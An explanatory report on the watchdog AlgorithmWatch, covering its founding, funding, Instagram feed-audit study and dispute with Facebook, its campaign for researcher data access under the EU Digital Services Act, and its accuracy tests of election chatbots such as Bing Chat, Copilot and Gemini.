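# How AlgorithmWatch tries to change the use of algorithms and AI: evidence linked to advocacy

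## How AlgorithmWatch says it brings about change

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit organisation with offices in Berlin and Zurich. It investigates how companies and public authorities use algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI), and campaigns for rules on their use. It first worked on automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people, for example on credit, benefits or policing. It now also works on social media feeds, chatbots, and the energy and labour that go into AI. The organisation is small and cannot compel anyone to act, so it can change how a system works only by finding something out and getting somebody else to act on it.

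### Berlin and Zurich

AlgorithmWatch (2016) announced its launch on 4 May of that year, during re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. It had four founders: Lorena Jaume-Palasí, a legal philosopher; Lorenz Matzat, a data journalist; Matthias Spielkamp, a journalist who still runs the organisation; and Katharina Zweig, a professor who studies algorithms. They opened with a manifesto of five theses. *Das ADM Manifesto*, by Jaume-Palasí, Matzat and colleagues (2016), argued that ADM is never neutral and that everyone who creates it, not only the developers, is responsible for its results. It also argued that ADM processes must be intelligible to be under democratic control, and that democratic societies have a duty to make them intelligible through technology, regulation and oversight bodies. The last thesis was that society must decide how much of its freedom to hand over to ADM.

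Journalism supplied the model. Bruns (2025), in *A Brief History of AlgorithmWatch and Its Fight for Algorithmic Accountability*, took notes on a keynote in which Spielkamp looked back over ten years of this work. The inspiration was a report by Nick Diakopoulos, "Algorithmic Accountability Reporting", which called for investigations into the power that algorithms have over society. Such investigations needed a reporter's speed and style more than an academic's, but newsrooms were in financial trouble themselves. That left room for an organisation that would do data journalism with philanthropic money. The founders began unpaid. (Bruns is a sympathetic witness: he describes Spielkamp as a partner in his own research centre.)

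The Berlin organisation has been a non-profit limited company, AW AlgorithmWatch gGmbH, since 2017. Spielkamp owns half of it, and Christina Elmer, a professor of data journalism, and Angela Müller, who holds a doctorate in law, own a quarter each. An unpaid supervisory board of three oversees the management. The Swiss organisation, AlgorithmWatch CH, says that its German counterpart planned it at the end of 2019 with support from a fund of the retail group Migros, and that its first director, Anna Mätzener, opened the Zurich office in September 2020.

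AlgorithmWatch's Zurich organisation is legally separate from the Berlin company, but the two share people and a programme. Swiss register data republished by graph.swiss list the Zurich organisation as an association with its own charitable purposes, and the Berlin company states in AlgorithmWatch's *Transparency & Governance reporting* that it has no legal links with any other organisation. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Shareholders*, Spielkamp is president of the Swiss association, while Müller directs it and sits on the Berlin executive board. She became a Berlin shareholder in February 2024, when Matzat left, and Spielkamp said in AlgorithmWatch's *On our own behalf* (2024) that this would bring the two organisations closer together. They publish identical statements of vision, mission and values.

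### From four verbs to two steps

Charities often write down a theory of change, an account of how their activities lead to the results they want. AlgorithmWatch does not appear to have published one under that name. An internal version may exist, since the Zurich team introduced a method for planning strategy in 2023, according to AlgorithmWatch CH's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (2024). Outsiders have to piece the account together from what the organisation has written about its approach, mission and funding.

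The earliest version, AlgorithmWatch's *Mission Statement*, takes the tone of an expert adviser and describes the organisation's work with four verbs. "Watch" meant analysing the effects of ADM on human behaviour and pointing out ethical conflicts. "Explain" meant telling the public how ADM processes work, and "network" meant linking experts from different disciplines. Under "engage", the organisation offered to help develop "ideas and strategies to achieve intelligibility".

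The current version, AlgorithmWatch's *Our Approach*, describes a two-step process called "evidence-based advocacy". The organisation first gathers evidence through scientific studies, investigative journalism and policy analysis. "On this basis" it develops recommendations and promotes them through policy work, campaigns and communications. Advocacy now has a fixed place after research, and its credibility depends on the evidence gathered. The aim has also shifted from making systems intelligible to shaping the rules that govern them. AlgorithmWatch's *Vision, Mission & Values* goes further, promising to "publicly call out misuses" and campaign for accountability. The change is limited, however, since the manifesto already called for regulation and oversight bodies, and the earlier networking continues as "community" building.

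The organisation groups its work under three topics:

- **AI and fundamental rights** covers decisions about individuals at work, in education, in policing and in social benefits.
- **AI, society and democracy** covers social media algorithms, chatbots and deepfakes.
- **AI, power and sustainability** covers the concentration of the industry in a few companies, its environmental footprint and its working conditions.

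### The chain and what it assumes

Together, these texts describe a process in which AlgorithmWatch investigates a system that a company or authority uses and publishes the result with a demand, and then a company or lawmaker responds. Each step rests on an assumption that could be wrong.

When AlgorithmWatch chooses a system to investigate, it assumes that the systems worth worrying about are already in use and that outsiders can identify them. Spielkamp (2017), in *AlgorithmWatch*, listed the lack of criteria for deciding what to watch as one of the young organisation's main challenges. AlgorithmWatch argues separately for focusing on present systems rather than speculative future ones.

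People outside a company often cannot see enough of a system to investigate what it does, because the company holds the data. AlgorithmWatch has tried to overcome this by collecting data from volunteers, as in its study of Instagram, and by lobbying for a legal right to data. According to Bruns's account of the keynote, the emphasis has shifted from the organisation's own audits towards that right.

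AlgorithmWatch expects publication to create pressure. In its *Annual Report 2024*, Spielkamp writes that companies often know what is going wrong and "act only when pressured from the outside". This is too strong as a general claim, because companies also fix faults that drive customers away or expose them to lawsuits, and an organisation whose job is to apply pressure will mostly notice the cases where pressure came first. The weaker claim that a company has less reason to fix a harm nobody has noticed is enough to justify publishing.

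Findings do not lead to demands as automatically as the phrase "on this basis" suggests. Evidence that a system makes mistakes can support repairing it, requiring disclosure or banning it. In May 2024, AlgorithmWatch told a committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, that Germany should ban remote biometric identification in public spaces without exceptions, because the technology places everyone under permanent surveillance and suspicion. This argument is about rights, so it does not rest on error rates and more accurate technology would not answer it. Research can show that such systems are in use and how they affect people, but the demand for a ban also requires a judgement about what a free society should tolerate.

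The last link depends on the assumptions that AlgorithmWatch's work caused the response and that the response reduced the harm. The first is hard to establish even in favourable cases. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot began to block questions about German elections in 2024, after AlgorithmWatch had tested it. Spielkamp wrote "We forced their hand", while Bruns noted more carefully that the tests "seemed to result" in the change.

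Where the response is a law, it is usually the Digital Services Act (DSA) or the AI Act. The DSA, the EU law on online platforms and search engines, requires the largest services to assess the systemic risks they pose to society, for example to elections or fundamental rights, and to give researchers data. The AI Act, an EU regulation of June 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. Systems in sensitive areas such as hiring or policing can count as "high-risk" and face stricter duties. A package of amendments in 2026, the AI Omnibus, delayed some duties and added new bans. AlgorithmWatch lobbied over both laws and now tries to get authorities to enforce them.

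The chain leaves out some of what the organisation does. In *From evidence to impact*, a text about a three-year grant from the foundation Stiftung Mercator, AlgorithmWatch also undertakes to advise people affected by ADM on their legal remedies and to show public administrations how to use such systems responsibly. Neither activity depends on media coverage or a new law. AlgorithmWatch also claims in the text that digital rights groups in Germany have too little influence partly because they have too little money, and that any one of the large environmental organisations probably has more money than all of them combined. On that view, building up the organisation is part of the strategy.

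### Who does what

AlgorithmWatch divides the work among four teams. Journalists report on automation in Europe and write a newsletter, which had 8,300 subscribers at the end of 2024. A tech research team, set up in summer 2024, runs the larger technical studies. The policy team turns findings into statements on draft laws and testifies in parliament. A communications and campaigns team, which reached its full size in 2024, tries to find an audience for the findings. According to the AlgorithmWatch report, the organization received nearly 200 press mentions that year.

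AlgorithmWatch's findings often reach the public through other media outlets. The satirical television show *ZDF Magazin Royale* took up its research on AI at Europe's borders. More recently, AlgorithmWatch and the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory found that the European Commission had copied an amendment proposed by Microsoft and an industry group into its policy on data centres, which keeps the energy use of individual centres confidential. Investigate Europe, a journalists' collective, published the story.

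Formal lobbying is a small part of the whole, at least in Germany. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the organisation's entry in the German federal lobby register, gives €30,001 to €40,000 for lobbying in 2025, less than 2 percent of the company's spending, and the equivalent of 0.51 full-time posts spread over seven named people. The entry covers contacts with the Bundestag and the federal government only, so work in Brussels comes on top. It names five aims:

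- an AI supervisor that ordinary people can easily reach, along with a national ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, as part of applying the AI Act in Germany;
- protection against algorithmic discrimination in the equal treatment law;
- better data protection for employees;
- a public register of the AI that state bodies use;
- the removal of new biometric surveillance powers from police bills.

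### A worked example: the reporting fellowship

The journalism team's fellowship is an example of this chain in practice, involving money, reporting and a regulator. AlgorithmWatch started the Fellowship in Algorithmic Accountability Reporting in 2023 and ran two more rounds in 2024. Eight journalists from seven countries received coaching and a stipend of €7,200. Their subjects included algorithmic management in courts and the effect of streaming platforms' algorithms on musicians. One fellow organised a crowdsourced investigation in Basel to find out how a vending machine operator decided what to sell in each neighbourhood.

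Several fellows then worked with AlgorithmWatch and the news agency Agence France-Presse on a joint investigation into automation in financial services, including the automatic closing of customers' bank accounts. The results appeared in the Spanish newspaper *El País* and in a podcast series in French, English and German, which took them well beyond the organisation's own readers.

The fellowship also produced *Weaponizing Financial Systems* (Gökçe, Russo and Heinonen, 2024), a report on Turkish political refugees in Europe who had lost access to banking. A separate organisation, instituDE, published it in August 2024. In its press release, instituDE accuses Turkey of using rules against money laundering and terrorist financing to target perceived political threats. Banks everywhere must apply such rules, so a government that labels its critics terrorists may be able to cut them off from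 bank accounts in other countries.

AlgorithmWatch's annual report adds that the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, "referenced the report". This is the closest thing to an outcome in the example, but it is weak evidence. AlgorithmWatch does not name the EBA document, describe any effect, mention any demand it had put to the regulator, or claim that any refugee got an account back. The EBA also knew about the problem before the report. It had told banks 17 months earlier not to deny customers access on unsubstantiated money-laundering grounds (European Banking Authority, *EBA issues Guidelines to challenge unwarranted de-risking*, 2023). *Debanking is a 'top 3' issue for EU consumers, EBA says* (O'Donoghue) reports that the authority's consumer report for 2024/25 ranked such refusals third among consumer problems in the EU. The reference suggests that the fellows'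 work reached a regulator already concerned with the subject.

### Money and independence

All of this costs about €2 million a year. AlgorithmWatch's *financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026) reports an income of €2,010,861 for the Berlin company. Grants provided €1,928,193 of this, or about 96 percent, and donations provided €35,379. The company employed 27 people on average, up from 21.5 in 2024. It ended the year with a loss of about €10,000, after a surplus of €340,658 the year before.

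Four funders each gave more than a tenth of the budget, and the largest was the German state.

| Funder | Amount in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Federal Ministry for Education, Family Affairs, Senior Citizens, Women and Youth | €420,001–430,000 |
| Alfred Landecker Foundation | €270,001–280,000 |
| Schöpflin Stiftung | €270,001–280,000 |
| Stiftung Mercator | €230,001–240,000 |

These figures, from the Lobbyregister, add up to about 60 percent of income. The ministry's money funded a consortium project under a federal programme for democracy.

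To keep funders from influencing its findings, AlgorithmWatch has a rule that it accepts only funding that "does not compromise our ability to address issues freely, thoroughly and objectively". AlgorithmWatch's *Corporate Donations* adds that the organisation may refuse a company's gift and will refund it in case of doubt. AlgorithmWatch applies the rule itself, so outsiders have to rely on its disclosures and conduct. Its conduct is somewhat reassuring, because in July 2026 it still listed opposition to surveillance powers in a federal police bill among its lobbying aims, even though a federal ministry was its largest funder.

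Funders can have influence without changing any conclusions, by paying for work on some questions and not others. Alfred Landecker Foundation's *Auditing Algorithms for Systemic Risks* describes one project funded this way. AlgorithmWatch would probably have chosen the topic anyway, but a topic that no foundation likes is less likely to be investigated. The funding rule does not address this, though longer-term money does to a degree. Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung's *Bericht über die freiwillige Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31.12.2025* (2026) states that most funding remains tied to projects, but that in 2025 the organisation raised substantial sums for its own upkeep, so some salaries no longer end when a project does.

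Losing a funder may be the more immediate danger. Bruns's notes on the 2025 keynote mention growing political pressure on funding for organisations like AlgorithmWatch, and a need for more varied sources. The ministry alone provided about a fifth of the Berlin company's income that year, roughly twelve times as much as all donations.

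## Auditing platforms with volunteers' data, and the campaign for legal access

In early 2020 AlgorithmWatch began to study how Instagram decides which pictures to show its users, without help from Instagram's owner, Facebook (now Meta). Facebook rejected the findings and later objected to the method. AlgorithmWatch then closed the project and used the closure as an argument in its campaign for a legal right to platform data.

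### How the Instagram study worked

Instagram gives every user a different feed, so a single feed shows only what the ranking algorithm does for one person. With data donation, many volunteers share what a platform shows them, and researchers look for patterns across the group. *Fulfilling data access obligations* covers projects in which users request their own data from the platform under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and pass on the file. AlgorithmWatch instead recorded volunteers' feeds directly, with a browser add-on.

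*Undress or fail* (Schacht, 2020), the study's methods paper, describes the set-up. The team chose 46 Instagram accounts, 31 run by women and 15 by men, whose owners earned money through the site, for example from sponsored posts. It recruited 31 volunteers, who installed the add-on in Firefox and each followed three of the accounts. At regular intervals the add-on opened the volunteer's feed and read the posts at the top, usually twelve. Whenever a post came from a chosen account, the add-on sent a record to a database. Schacht calls each record an "encounter", although the volunteer may not have been looking at the screen.

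The team also collected the photos that the accounts posted and ran them through Google Vision, an image recognition service that labels pictures. Schacht counted a post as showing female nudity if the labels included "brassiere", "lingerie", "undergarment" or "bikini", so "nudity" here means underwear or swimwear. For men, the labels were "barechested" and "bodybuilder". Google Vision also rated how likely each picture was to be "racy", its term for sexually suggestive.

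The measure is the share of encounters that show nudity, divided by the share of created posts that show it. If Instagram's ranking made no difference, this ratio should be close to 1. Between 31 January and 20 May 2020, the accounts that at least one volunteer followed published 1,831 posts with photos, of which 244, or 13.3 percent, showed female nudity. The add-on logged 2,924 encounters with photo posts, of which 609, or 20.8 percent, showed female nudity. The ratio is 1.56, so the share of pictures of women in underwear or bikinis was 56 percent higher in the feeds than in what the accounts posted.

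| Content of the post | Share of posts created | Share of encounters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nudity | 13.3% (244 of 1,831) | 20.8% (609 of 2,924) | 1.56 |
| Male nudity | 7.0% (129 of 1,831) | 9.5% (278 of 2,924) | 1.35 |
| "Racy" pictures | 38.5% (705 of 1,831) | 48.3% (1,413 of 2,924) | 1.26 |

*Undress or fail*, Kayser-Bril's news article of the same name, reported slightly different numbers. Its sample was 26 volunteers, 37 accounts and 1,737 posts, and its figures were 54 percent for women and 28 percent for men. Pictures of food or landscapes were about 60 percent less likely to appear.

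### What the numbers support

Facebook told AlgorithmWatch the research was "flawed in a number of ways". It said Instagram ranks posts based on what a user has shown an interest in, "not on arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear". According to AlgorithmWatch, the company never listed the flaws, but Schacht's paper contains enough detail for readers to find some.

To check whether the gap could be due to chance, Schacht used a two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference between two shares by the difference that random sampling would typically produce. The result for female nudity is about 6.6, and anything above 1.64 counts as significant at the level Schacht chose. However, the test assumes that observations are independent, and these were not. The add-on logged 3,177 encounters with only 549 different posts, so it recorded the average post almost six times. Schacht counted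 repeats on purpose, because showing a post repeatedly is a way of promoting it. That is a good reason to include repeats in the ratio, but they are not independent evidence. By the same formula, the gap would still be significant if the 2,924 encounters carried as much information as roughly 60 independent ones. But only 26 volunteers sent any data, and a very few of them sent a large share of it, so it is not certain that the gap is significant.

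More seriously, the uneven contributions can create a gap even when the algorithm favours nothing. Suppose one volunteer follows accounts that post 100 pictures, 40 of them showing bikinis, and another follows accounts that post 100 pictures, none showing bikinis. Bikinis then appear in 20 percent of everything posted. If each feed shows bikinis in exactly the proportion they were posted, but the first volunteer's add-on logs 900 encounters and the second's logs 100, bikinis will make up 36 percent of encounters, a ratio of 1.8.

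Schacht recognised this danger and calculated the ratio separately for each volunteer with more than 30 donations, comparing that person's feed only with the accounts he or she followed. Most of these feeds showed the overall pattern, but about a third did not. This is the best evidence in the study, and it is more mixed than AlgorithmWatch made it sound. Schacht's summary reports the effect in "most, if not all" of the volunteers, and Kayser-Bril's article calls the exceptions a "small minority".

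Even a much larger sample would not establish the cause. Bikini pictures may get more likes, and a feed that ranks by popularity would then rank them higher without detecting bikinis. Kayser-Bril pointed to a 2015 patent in which Facebook engineers described how they could predict a picture's engagement from the behaviour of all users and from features that included the "state of undress" of the people in it. The patent shows that Facebook's engineers had considered this method, but not that Instagram used it. Facebook's denial does not rule out the popularity explanation.

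The cause may not matter much to people who depend on Instagram. One food entrepreneur with 53,000 followers told AlgorithmWatch that few of them seemed to see her posts except when she wore a swimsuit. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. Instagram could delete a rule that favours nudity, but a preference that comes from users would persist until the company gave popularity less weight.

Kayser-Bril conceded that the results cover only the volunteers' feeds, and that nobody can reach definitive conclusions without Facebook's internal data. The headline, that the algorithm "strong-arms users into showing skin", is a much stronger claim. The data are fair evidence that most of these volunteers saw a disproportionate amount of skin, but weak evidence about Instagram as a whole.

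In 2021, AlgorithmWatch used the same tool to study politics. Ahead of the Dutch election in March, it found that politicians probably reached more people if they kept text out of their pictures. It found no advantage for the far right, but it had followed few far-right politicians, and a couple of very active accounts dominated the data on them. For the German election campaign, the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* analysed the same number of accounts for each party. Posts by politicians of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) appeared much higher in volunteers' feeds, on average, than those of other parties. AlgorithmWatch was more careful than it had been in 2020 when it summarised these results in *Instagram algorithm*. It wrote that they do not prove favouritism, because AfD politicians might just be better at using the algorithm, for example by posting more faces and less text.

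### The dispute with Facebook

About 1,500 people installed the add-on during the project. According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook asked for a meeting in early May 2021 and said that the project broke the company's terms of service, which ban automated data collection. Facebook said it would have to move to "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the issue. It also argued that the add-on violated the GDPR, because the feeds contained pictures from people who had never agreed to take part.

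AlgorithmWatch replied that the volunteers were only sharing what Facebook had shown them, and that its own server deleted other people's data on arrival. Neither point fully answers the objection, because terms of service can forbid people to collect data automatically even from their own feeds, and data deleted on arrival has still left the volunteer's browser. The dispute never went to court. On 13 July AlgorithmWatch ended the project, saying that an organisation of its size could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. It decided to delete the data, although its media partners kept anonymised copies.

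AlgorithmWatch made the story public in August, after Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with a similar add-on. Facebook disputed AlgorithmWatch's version, saying "We did not threaten to sue them" in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook*. The company said it had wanted AlgorithmWatch to comply with its terms and continue the research.

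The two accounts differ more over how to describe what happened than over the facts. Facebook confirmed that it had contacted AlgorithmWatch several times about its practices. The phrase "more formal engagement" does not mention a lawsuit, but a small organisation could reasonably read it as a threat of one. AlgorithmWatch says Facebook "forced" it to stop, but it is more exact to say that it chose to stop because it could not risk finding out whether Facebook meant to sue.

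### From the shutdown to the Digital Services Act

The EU was negotiating the DSA at the time. The European Commission's draft of December 2020 already gave "vetted researchers" access to platform data, but only if they had academic affiliations. In an open letter, which the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 also published, AlgorithmWatch and its allies described the shutdown and asked lawmakers to extend access to civil society organisations and journalists, and to stop platforms from using terms of service against researchers. The letter had the support of 35 organisations and 6,126 individuals.

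In November 2021 AlgorithmWatch and the campaign group Global Witness wrote to the members of the European Parliament's internal market committee. They repeated the request for civil society access and asked the committee to delete a clause that let platforms refuse data by citing trade secrets. The committee then approved a text that granted the access and removed the clause. On the day of the vote, AlgorithmWatch wrote in *DSA milestone* that the result "shows that our work has made an impact". When negotiators agreed on the final law in April 2022, AlgorithmWatch told the signatories of its *Open Letter to EU Lawmakers* (2021) that civil society access was "an incredibly important win".

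AlgorithmWatch cannot take the credit for researcher access itself, because the Commission had proposed it seven months before the Instagram project closed. The organisation had argued for access in 2020, but so had many others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Keys to the Kingdom* includes even European politicians and regulators among those who called data access a key issue. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) notes that in a September 2026 keynote, Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German social science institute GESIS, credited the "many colleagues in the field" who had long lobbied for access.

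The claim is stronger for the extension to civil society. Soon after the letters arrived, Parliament changed its text in the direction the signatories had requested, and AlgorithmWatch could offer lawmakers a European example of a watchdog that had stopped its research out of fear of a platform. But the signatories also included Access Now, European Digital Rights and the Mozilla Foundation, which have their own influence in Brussels, and AlgorithmWatch names no lawmaker whom the letters persuaded. AlgorithmWatch probably helped to win the extension, but it is unknown whether the extension would have failed without it.

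The final law also gave the campaign less than the committee had given it. A platform can again object that a request for internal data would endanger its trade secrets, although it must then propose an alternative.

### Two routes to data

Article 40 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU, and it sets different rules for public and internal data.

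Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as posts and their view counts. Companies must give access to this data without undue delay to researchers who are studying systemic risks. Both academics and researchers at non-profit organisations qualify. They apply to the platform, which decides whether to give them access.

Article 40(4) covers data that outsiders cannot see, such as records of what an algorithm recommended to each user. To get it, researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, which checks the application and forwards it to the company. The company may accept the request or suggest an amendment, as *Regulating pressing systemic risks* explains. Ireland's regulator makes most of the decisions, because most of the large platforms have their European base there. Applicants need a research affiliation, independence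 from commercial interests and strict data security, and they must file a separate application for each platform. They must also publish their results free of charge, according to NetLab UFRJ's *Regulating Data Transparency in Social Media*.

Weller told her audience that only researchers at academic institutions can apply under Article 40(4). The DSA's preamble, however, also includes civil society organisations that do scientific research to support a public interest mission. Still, AlgorithmWatch's "win" is much more secure for public data than for internal data.

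When a platform refuses researchers access to data, they depend heavily on regulators. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, but EU case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking the DSA (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

### How access has worked since 2025

The route to internal data opened late because it needed a delegated act, secondary legislation that sets out the procedure. AlgorithmWatch had been waiting for the act since February 2024, when it made an early request for data about chatbots. The Commission adopted it in July 2025, and it came into force on 29 October. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, expected the first decisions in late February 2026. By 19 May the regulators had received 49 applications and were still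 assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Weller said that the regulators had not approved any.

AlgorithmWatch tested the route to public data with what it called a "mass request". On 3 October 2025, it joined the Mozilla Foundation, the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory and other groups in asking the largest social media platforms for the 1,000 most-viewed public posts in each EU country. Such a list would cover a large part of what people see. In one random sample of YouTube videos, 4 percent drew 94 percent of the views. LinkedIn, YouTube, Meta and X declined. TikTok said it was considering the request and then declined too, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Tell YouTube, TikTok, Meta, LinkedIn and X*.

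The organisers see this as platforms plainly ignoring the law, and they may be right. But the companies could argue that users cannot see a ranked list of viral posts, even though each post is public. Oliver Marsh, who leads AlgorithmWatch's technical research, had said in its *Reality check and a special present* (2025) that it was prepared to challenge a rejection.

By May 2026 the European Commission had opened several proceedings to enforce the public-data rule and accepted commitments from AliExpress, an online marketplace. It had also issued its first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) reports the Commission's objection that researchers could no longer access data independently.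 This comes close to the protection that the open letter had sought in 2021. AlgorithmWatch had complained in October 2025 that X refused it data on "nudification" services, which use AI to undress people in photos, but the Commission had already opened its case in December 2023. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

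Neither Meta nor TikTok has been fined over researcher access. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both put up barriers to researchers who request public data, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Two months later Democracy Reporting International (2025) judged their systems the most restrictive of those it had analysed. TikTok makes civil society researchers work inside a closed environment, where it audits every script they run and lets them export only aggregated results. Meta also limits exports to aggregates. Researchers could therefore count posts but would struggle to show anyone the posts they had counted.

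Applicants for internal data face a different obstacle, because they have to specify what they want without knowing what the company holds. *The Great Data Standoff* treats this as a standoff built into the procedure. The DSA requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these "highly superficial so far". Pierri and colleagues, who took part in a pilot programme and in meetings with platforms, describe a circle in which researchers need data to win grants and need grants to get through the data application. Some platforms proposed that researchers state their hypotheses and let the company test them. Others alluded to legal action against researchers and non-profits, much as AlgorithmWatch believed Facebook had done in 2021.

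Researchers who wanted to repeat the Instagram study with Meta's own data would need the harder of the two routes because, although the posts an account publishes are public, the selection Instagram shows each follower is not. To tell whether Instagram favors nudity itself or just popular pictures, they would also need the company's ranking scores or the results of its A/B tests, in which a platform shows different versions of a feature to different groups of users. Weller says researchers have asked for this test data, and advises them to combine any data they get under the DSA with scraping and data donations.

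## Testing chatbots and campaigning on the EU AI Act

When Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, AlgorithmWatch had something easier to study than Instagram. Researchers need volunteers to find out what a feed shows people, but anyone can ask a chatbot a question and record the answer. Over the next three years, the organisation shifted its emphasis towards generative AI, which produces text, images or other media, and towards the AI Act. It also continued its work on platforms. In 2024, for example, it reported to the European Commission that Meta's dashboard for the European Parliament election had severe problems.

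### Bing Chat and the elections of 2023

The first test covered three elections in October 2023: the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse and the Swiss federal election. AlgorithmWatch worked with AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. Their report, *Generative AI and elections* (2023), describes how academics and journalists helped to draft questions that voters might ask Bing Chat (now Microsoft Copilot). The questions covered voting procedures, polls, candidates and party positions. Software then put each question to the chatbot in a fresh browser with a German or Swiss internet address and no search history. The team wrote 3,515 prompts but could use only 867 because Bing's checks for automated visitors kept interrupting the work. The team repeated these 867 prompts between 21 August and 2 October and collected 5,759 answers.

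Thirteen people classified 1,374 of the chatbots' answers. Any answer with false information counted as a factual error. An answer without errors counted as evasive if it was a refusal, changed the subject or came with a disclaimer. The remaining answers counted as accurate.

| Language | Answers | Accurate | Evasive | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% |
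| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% |

Some of Bing Chat's errors were serious. It made up scandals about candidates and often named Volker Bouffier as the conservatives' lead candidate in Hesse, although he had left politics more than a year before. When the team asked who was standing in Hesse, the chatbot gave outdated names on 21 August, the right names three days later and outdated names again the following week. The correct information was therefore online, but the chatbot didn't use it consistently.

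The finding that almost a third of the answers contained errors holds for these questions, but it does not measure how often real voters got false information. The researchers chose the questions and counted repeats of the same one, and in most cases a single person judged each answer. The figure also understates how often the chatbot erred when it did answer, because it includes answers that avoided the question. Without those, half of the answers contained an error (420 of 836). That share was 57 percent in German, 56 percent in French and 28 percent in English, so French did better than German in the table only because Bing Chat evaded more questions in French. These shares are somewhat too high, because correct answers with a disclaimer counted as evasive and were therefore left out.

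The researchers gave Microsoft some examples before the elections, and the company said it had corrected some of the answers. A month later, the researchers tried the same prompts again, along with 14 that Microsoft had not seen, and found little change. They concluded that Microsoft was "unable or unwilling" to fix the problem and that generative AI needed regulation.

### How many voters asked

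In February 2024, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics used the DSA to ask Microsoft and Google how people were using their chatbots, because error rates do not show how many people saw the errors. In its annual report, AlgorithmWatch calls this "possibly the world's first" data access request under the law. The Bundestag's digital committee discussed the request at a hearing.

AlgorithmWatch's next study used some basic data from Microsoft. In the four days around each of three German state elections in September 2024, Copilot received a few thousand queries that were probably about the elections. The three states have several million voters, so Copilot can have directly misinformed only a small fraction of them. Some of the users may have been looking for the results. However, ChatGPT had many more users than Copilot, and AlgorithmWatch had no comparable data for it.

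### The 2024 study

The elections took place in Saxony and Thuringia on 1 September 2024 and in Brandenburg on 22 September. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* summarises the study, which used 817 prompts on 14 topics, from voting dates to candidates' positions. Between 29 July and 30 September the team collected 598,717 responses from four models.

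| Model | Access | Inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Chatbot | About 5–10% of the questions it answered |
| Google Gemini | Programming interface | 45% before the first two elections, 60% before the third |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | Programming interface | About 30% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Programming interface | About 14% |

The models had particular trouble with a new party, the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, and sometimes invented names for it. They also merged candidates with other people of the same name. All the models reliably rejected calls for violence against politicians.

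AlgorithmWatch measured the rates for Gemini and the GPT models through the interfaces that software developers use, because Google and OpenAI prevented automated testing of their chatbots. The rates therefore do not describe what voters saw. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections*, Google objected that nobody could have reproduced the answers in its app or in a browser. AlgorithmWatch agreed that Gemini's chatbot was "extremely effective" at blocking election questions, but asked why Google did not apply the same safeguards to the interface, on which other products may depend.

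AI Forensics had already found this gap in its tests on the European and US elections. Romano, Stanusch and colleagues report in *Chatbots* that Gemini blocked 98 percent of election prompts on the web, but Google had not added the safeguards to the programming interface. Copilot blocked about half of the same prompts, and the web version of ChatGPT had no additional safeguard for elections. AlgorithmWatch's error rates for the GPT models may therefore be closer to what voters saw than its rates for Gemini.

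### Why Copilot changed

Microsoft changed Copilot on 28 August 2024, four days before the first two elections. In AlgorithmWatch's tests, the share of questions that Copilot blocked rose from about 35 percent to about 80 percent. Even after the change, blocking was weakest for questions about candidates and parties, with Copilot sometimes blocking only 2 percent of them. The study therefore does not support Spielkamp's claim in the annual report that Copilot went from answering nearly all questions about candidates to blocking over 80 percent of them.

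The annual report also gives two explanations for the change. In the editorial, Spielkamp presents it as proof that companies act only under outside pressure. In the chapter on technical research, AlgorithmWatch attributes it to "more effective data sharing" with Microsoft, which it calls an important exception among the companies. Both may be partly right, since pressure can give a company a reason to cooperate and the company can use test data to find what to repair. But the lessons for the next campaign differ, and Microsoft is a willing partner only in the second explanation.

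Much of the pressure on Microsoft came from outside AlgorithmWatch. In March 2024 the Commission asked the company about the risks of Bing's AI features, and on 17 May it made the request legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024). Kroet (2024) reported that Microsoft could face a hefty fine if it did not answer by 27 May. By then, Copilot was blocking many election questions. Democracy Reporting International's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* records that in tests on 22 and 24 May, Copilot refused every question about the European elections in English and Portuguese.

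Romano and colleagues attribute these safeguards to the Commission's request and to AI Forensics' investigations, including the one with AlgorithmWatch. They also found that Copilot blocked 90 percent of English prompts about the European elections but only 28 percent of German ones.

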